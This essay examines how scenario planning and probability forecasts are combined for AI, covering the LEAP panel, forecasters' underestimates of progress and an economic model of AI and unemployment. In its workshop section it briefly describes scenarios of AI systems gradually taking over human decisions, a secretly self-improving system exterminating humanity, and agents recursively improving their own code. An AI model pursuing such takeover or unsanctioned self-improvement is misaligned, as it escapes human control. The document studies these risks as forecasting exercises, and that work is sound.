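Some signposts are nearly useless for telling the scenarios apart. China's economy officially grew by 5.2% in 2023, so the answer to their question about growth above 10% was no. But such growth was unlikely even in the "Triumphant China" scenario. If the four scenarios were equally likely, and growth above 10% had a 5% chance in that scenario and none in the others, its absence would lower the probability of "Triumphant China" only from 25% to 24%.

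Signposts can also overlap. Seeing a second signpost with the same chances as the first would raise the probability of fast progress from 44% to 66%, provided the two were independent within each scenario. If the second always follows the first, it adds no information, and a planner who counts both will become too confident. The calculation also assumes that one of the three scenarios is true, and the 10%, 40% and 90% are themselves judgements about futures that haven't happened.

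### Trying it on AI

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop of this kind. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes four scenarios for 2030. In the first, society has stopped AI development at about the level people then expected of GPT-5. In the second, an international body controls the only superintelligence. In the third, competing companies' systems gradually take over decisions until the human population starts to fall. In the fourth, a system that a company has secretly allowed to improve itself wipes out humanity.

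Experts listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers turned about 20 of the most important into forecasting questions, mostly conditional ones about the chance of one event if another happens. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered a typical question. Forecasters put the chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if AI had caused a moderate catastrophe by then, and at 10% if it hadn't.

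They also considered a rule that would stop language models from calling on themselves through their own programming interfaces. They thought AI agents had a 90% chance of repeatedly improving their own software without the rule and a 67% chance with it. If the rule causes that whole difference, making its adoption ten percentage points more likely would lower the overall chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points. But a conditional forecast doesn't measure a policy's effect. A country that adopts such a rule may also have more cautious companies, or may have just had a bad accident, and either could explain part of the gap.

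The participants expected governments to do little. They gave compulsory reporting of large training runs a 15% chance by 2026. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. One such surprise is weak evidence against a 15% forecast. Aldred also reports no probabilities for the four scenarios, which is a larger gap in the exercise because readers cannot tell how much the answers favoured one scenario over another.

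Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman combine scenarios with forecasts in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and Metaculus. They break each scenario into drivers and observable signals, write questions about the signals, and keep the questions whose answers would be most useful. They then use the forecasts to revise the scenarios, and re-examine their assumptions when an answer surprises them.

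In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for signposts that would settle a disagreement. They asked eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The speed would count as tripled if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018.

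The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Supposing that AI had succeeded on day-long research tasks had little effect on either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

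The disagreement about whether progress will speed up turned out to be largely about whether AI will soon be able to carry out month-long research. This finding is useful but only suggestive, because it comes from 18 people. Two groups can also agree on a figure that is wrong.

No such signpost was found for the consequences. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for each of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and the world's energy use halving or doubling in a year, while the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%. When the two groups assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, their estimates rose by similar proportions, so they remained far apart.

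A conditional tree extends the idea to a chain of events. Forecasters estimate the chance of a first event, then the chance of a second both if the first happens and if it doesn't, and so on up to the outcome they care about. A tree with ten yes-or-no events has 2^10 = 1,024 end points, so its makers have to keep only the few questions likely to change people's minds.

Near-term questions that would narrow disagreement about the danger from AI may be hard to find. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes a project in which sceptical and worried forecasters each spent 25 to 100 hours working out why they disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. A typical pair, one from each side, differed by 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer to one of the project's best questions in 2030 would, on average, narrow that gap by about 1.2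 points. The two sides could explain each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause. They expected fairly similar things in the near future and very different things afterwards, so near-term questions can't do much to resolve their disagreement.

### The LEAP panel

The largest attempt to put numbers on the future of AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The panel surveys 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to *Introducing LEAP*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a year's forecasting tournament.

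The institute found no clear differences between the professions. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Economists weren't noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry. The wide disagreements were within each group.

One question in the first survey described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and the moderate scenario falls between the two. On average, the experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

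The institute first reported these as the chances of each scenario. But it had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a presidential candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

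Two panelists could both answer 23% and mean different things. One might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The other might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect everyone to recognise it if it happens. At least one participant later admitted to answering the simpler question about probability, and others probably did too, so the averages mix several kinds of answer.

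The institute chose its wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while the panel's votes will provide a definite number for scoring the forecasts. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, provided the text made clear that they referred to the best match. The institute later corrected its report and its announcement, and both now describe the 23% as a share of panelists. It could have avoided the confusion by asking separately what the world would be like and how the panel would vote.

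Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario wasn't slow. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stop improving had to choose this scenario as the closest match. Bouchard thought it was close to AGI and worried that such a high baseline would pull people's answers upwards. Murphy replied that "best match" covered slower futures too, that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

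METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 suggests that AI reached the slow scenario's level in software almost five years early. The scenario also has AI rarely solving difficult problems in new ways, which is no longer true of mathematics. Its household robots are still a fair test of slow progress. Bouchard's view that the scenario was extremely aggressive has held up badly as a prediction about software, but the complaint about the design still holds, because a question meant to discover what people expect needs an answer for those who expect very little.

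Wording can matter even more than this. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the same institute that asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when they answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

### What changed by June 2026

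In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey about how much AI will matter by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" like credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

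Respondents also forecast when AGI would arrive, defined as affordable AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The wording worked better this time because respondents estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert put that probability at 80% by 2100 and, if it happened, gave a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047.

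An expert who gave both median answers thinks there is only a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and her overall probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Newspapers could still easily shorten the two answers to "experts expect AGI by 2050".

Respondents also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and while it was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This increase was most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months.

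The next survey used the scenarios as conditions, so that nobody had to agree on how likely they were. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
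| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are median answers. Two ministers could use the same table even if one gave rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gave it 60%. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. The slow row will be useful for less time than the rapid one, because AI has already surpassed parts of the slow scenario.

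### Precise and too slow

A probability can rest on the same mistaken assumptions as a scenario. At the end of 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had collectively solved three of them, so the jump was smaller than it looked. Even so, the score matched what the median expert had expected by the end of 2030.

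AI progressed even faster in mathematics. Only 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of the public had predicted that AI would master the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 experts from the panel in August and September 2025, also covered the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave at most 30%. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, came in November 2026.

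The median expert's Brier score for this forecast was a respectable 0.32. But the score doesn't reflect how early the proof came, about fourteen years before the deadline. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would have meant only about 7% by November 2026, and most people would have put the early years lower because they expected AI to improve. A university that planned its mathematics courses around the 60% forecast would therefore have been badly unprepared.

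Many forecasters outside this panel also underestimated AI progress. In Todd's scoring of 18 months of AI forecasts, the public and the superforecasters were among the furthest behind. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a best FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026.

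As with the old forecasts of American energy use, averaging can't remove an error that nearly everybody shares, and a panel of 300 people then looks more reassuring than it should. The company leaders' better record isn't enough reason for planners to simply adopt their dates, because the leaders have products to sell and 18 months of fast progress favoured whoever had predicted the fastest progress. Numerical forecasts can still be corrected, because a panel that has underestimated progress on ten questions can see by how much and adjust its answer to the eleventh.

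### From the pace of AI to jobs

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model, published in September by the Anthropic Institute, that combines scenarios with numbers but doesn't assign them probabilities. The user chooses how much work AI will be able to do by 2030, how widely people will use it and how much it will speed that work up. The user also chooses how often AI replaces people instead of helping them, and how hard displaced workers find it to change occupation. The model then calculates what these assumptions would mean for the American economy.

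The researchers worked out three scenarios. They also had Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026, then ran the model on responses from the 3,259 who answered every question the model needed.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Median from survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Share of those on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
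| Productivity gain where they do | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

The public's answers lead to almost the same economy as the "substantial" scenario, but from different assumptions. People expect AI to be able to do nearly as much as in the extreme scenario but to replace workers about as rarely as in the modest one. Two people who agree about unemployment in 2030 may therefore disagree about nearly all of its causes, and the model makes such disagreements easy to see.

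Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the model, puts about 10% of respondents near the extreme scenario. This figure is a share of people, as in LEAP's disputed question, not the probability of the scenario.

A planner who wants probabilities has to assign them herself. If she gives the three scenarios the 30%, 50% and 20% from the earlier example, the weighted average unemployment rate is nearly 6%. When she revises those figures to 7%, 49% and 44% after seeing the signpost, the average rises to nearly 8%. Neither average describes any of the three economies, and almost all of the increase comes from the extreme one. She would do better to ask what the country could afford if 12% of workers had no job.

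The results also depend on assumptions that aren't about AI. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 9.7% higher than they would have been without AI. If the supply of buildings, machines and computers responds much less to higher returns, average wages end up 9.2% lower with the same AI. Unemployment among office and professional workers in that scenario ranges from 2.6% to 24%, depending on how readily their wages fall.

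All three scenarios also assume that employment in these occupations will shrink, which many people would dispute. LEAP's median expert had expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, and some economists who reviewed the model doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all. The model leaves out advanced robots, financial crises and catastrophes, and it can't produce an explosion in AI research. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge these omissions and stop at 2030 largely because the model leaves out advanced robots.

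They hope that data will show which scenario the country is in, perhaps within a year or two. But the three economies hardly differ until after 2027, so growth and unemployment are late signposts. Officials who want an earlier signpost should watch how much work people actually hand over to AI. In the model, this share starts in mid-2026 at about 10% of the tasks AI can affect, and by 2030 it reaches 20% in the modest scenario and 60% in the extreme one.
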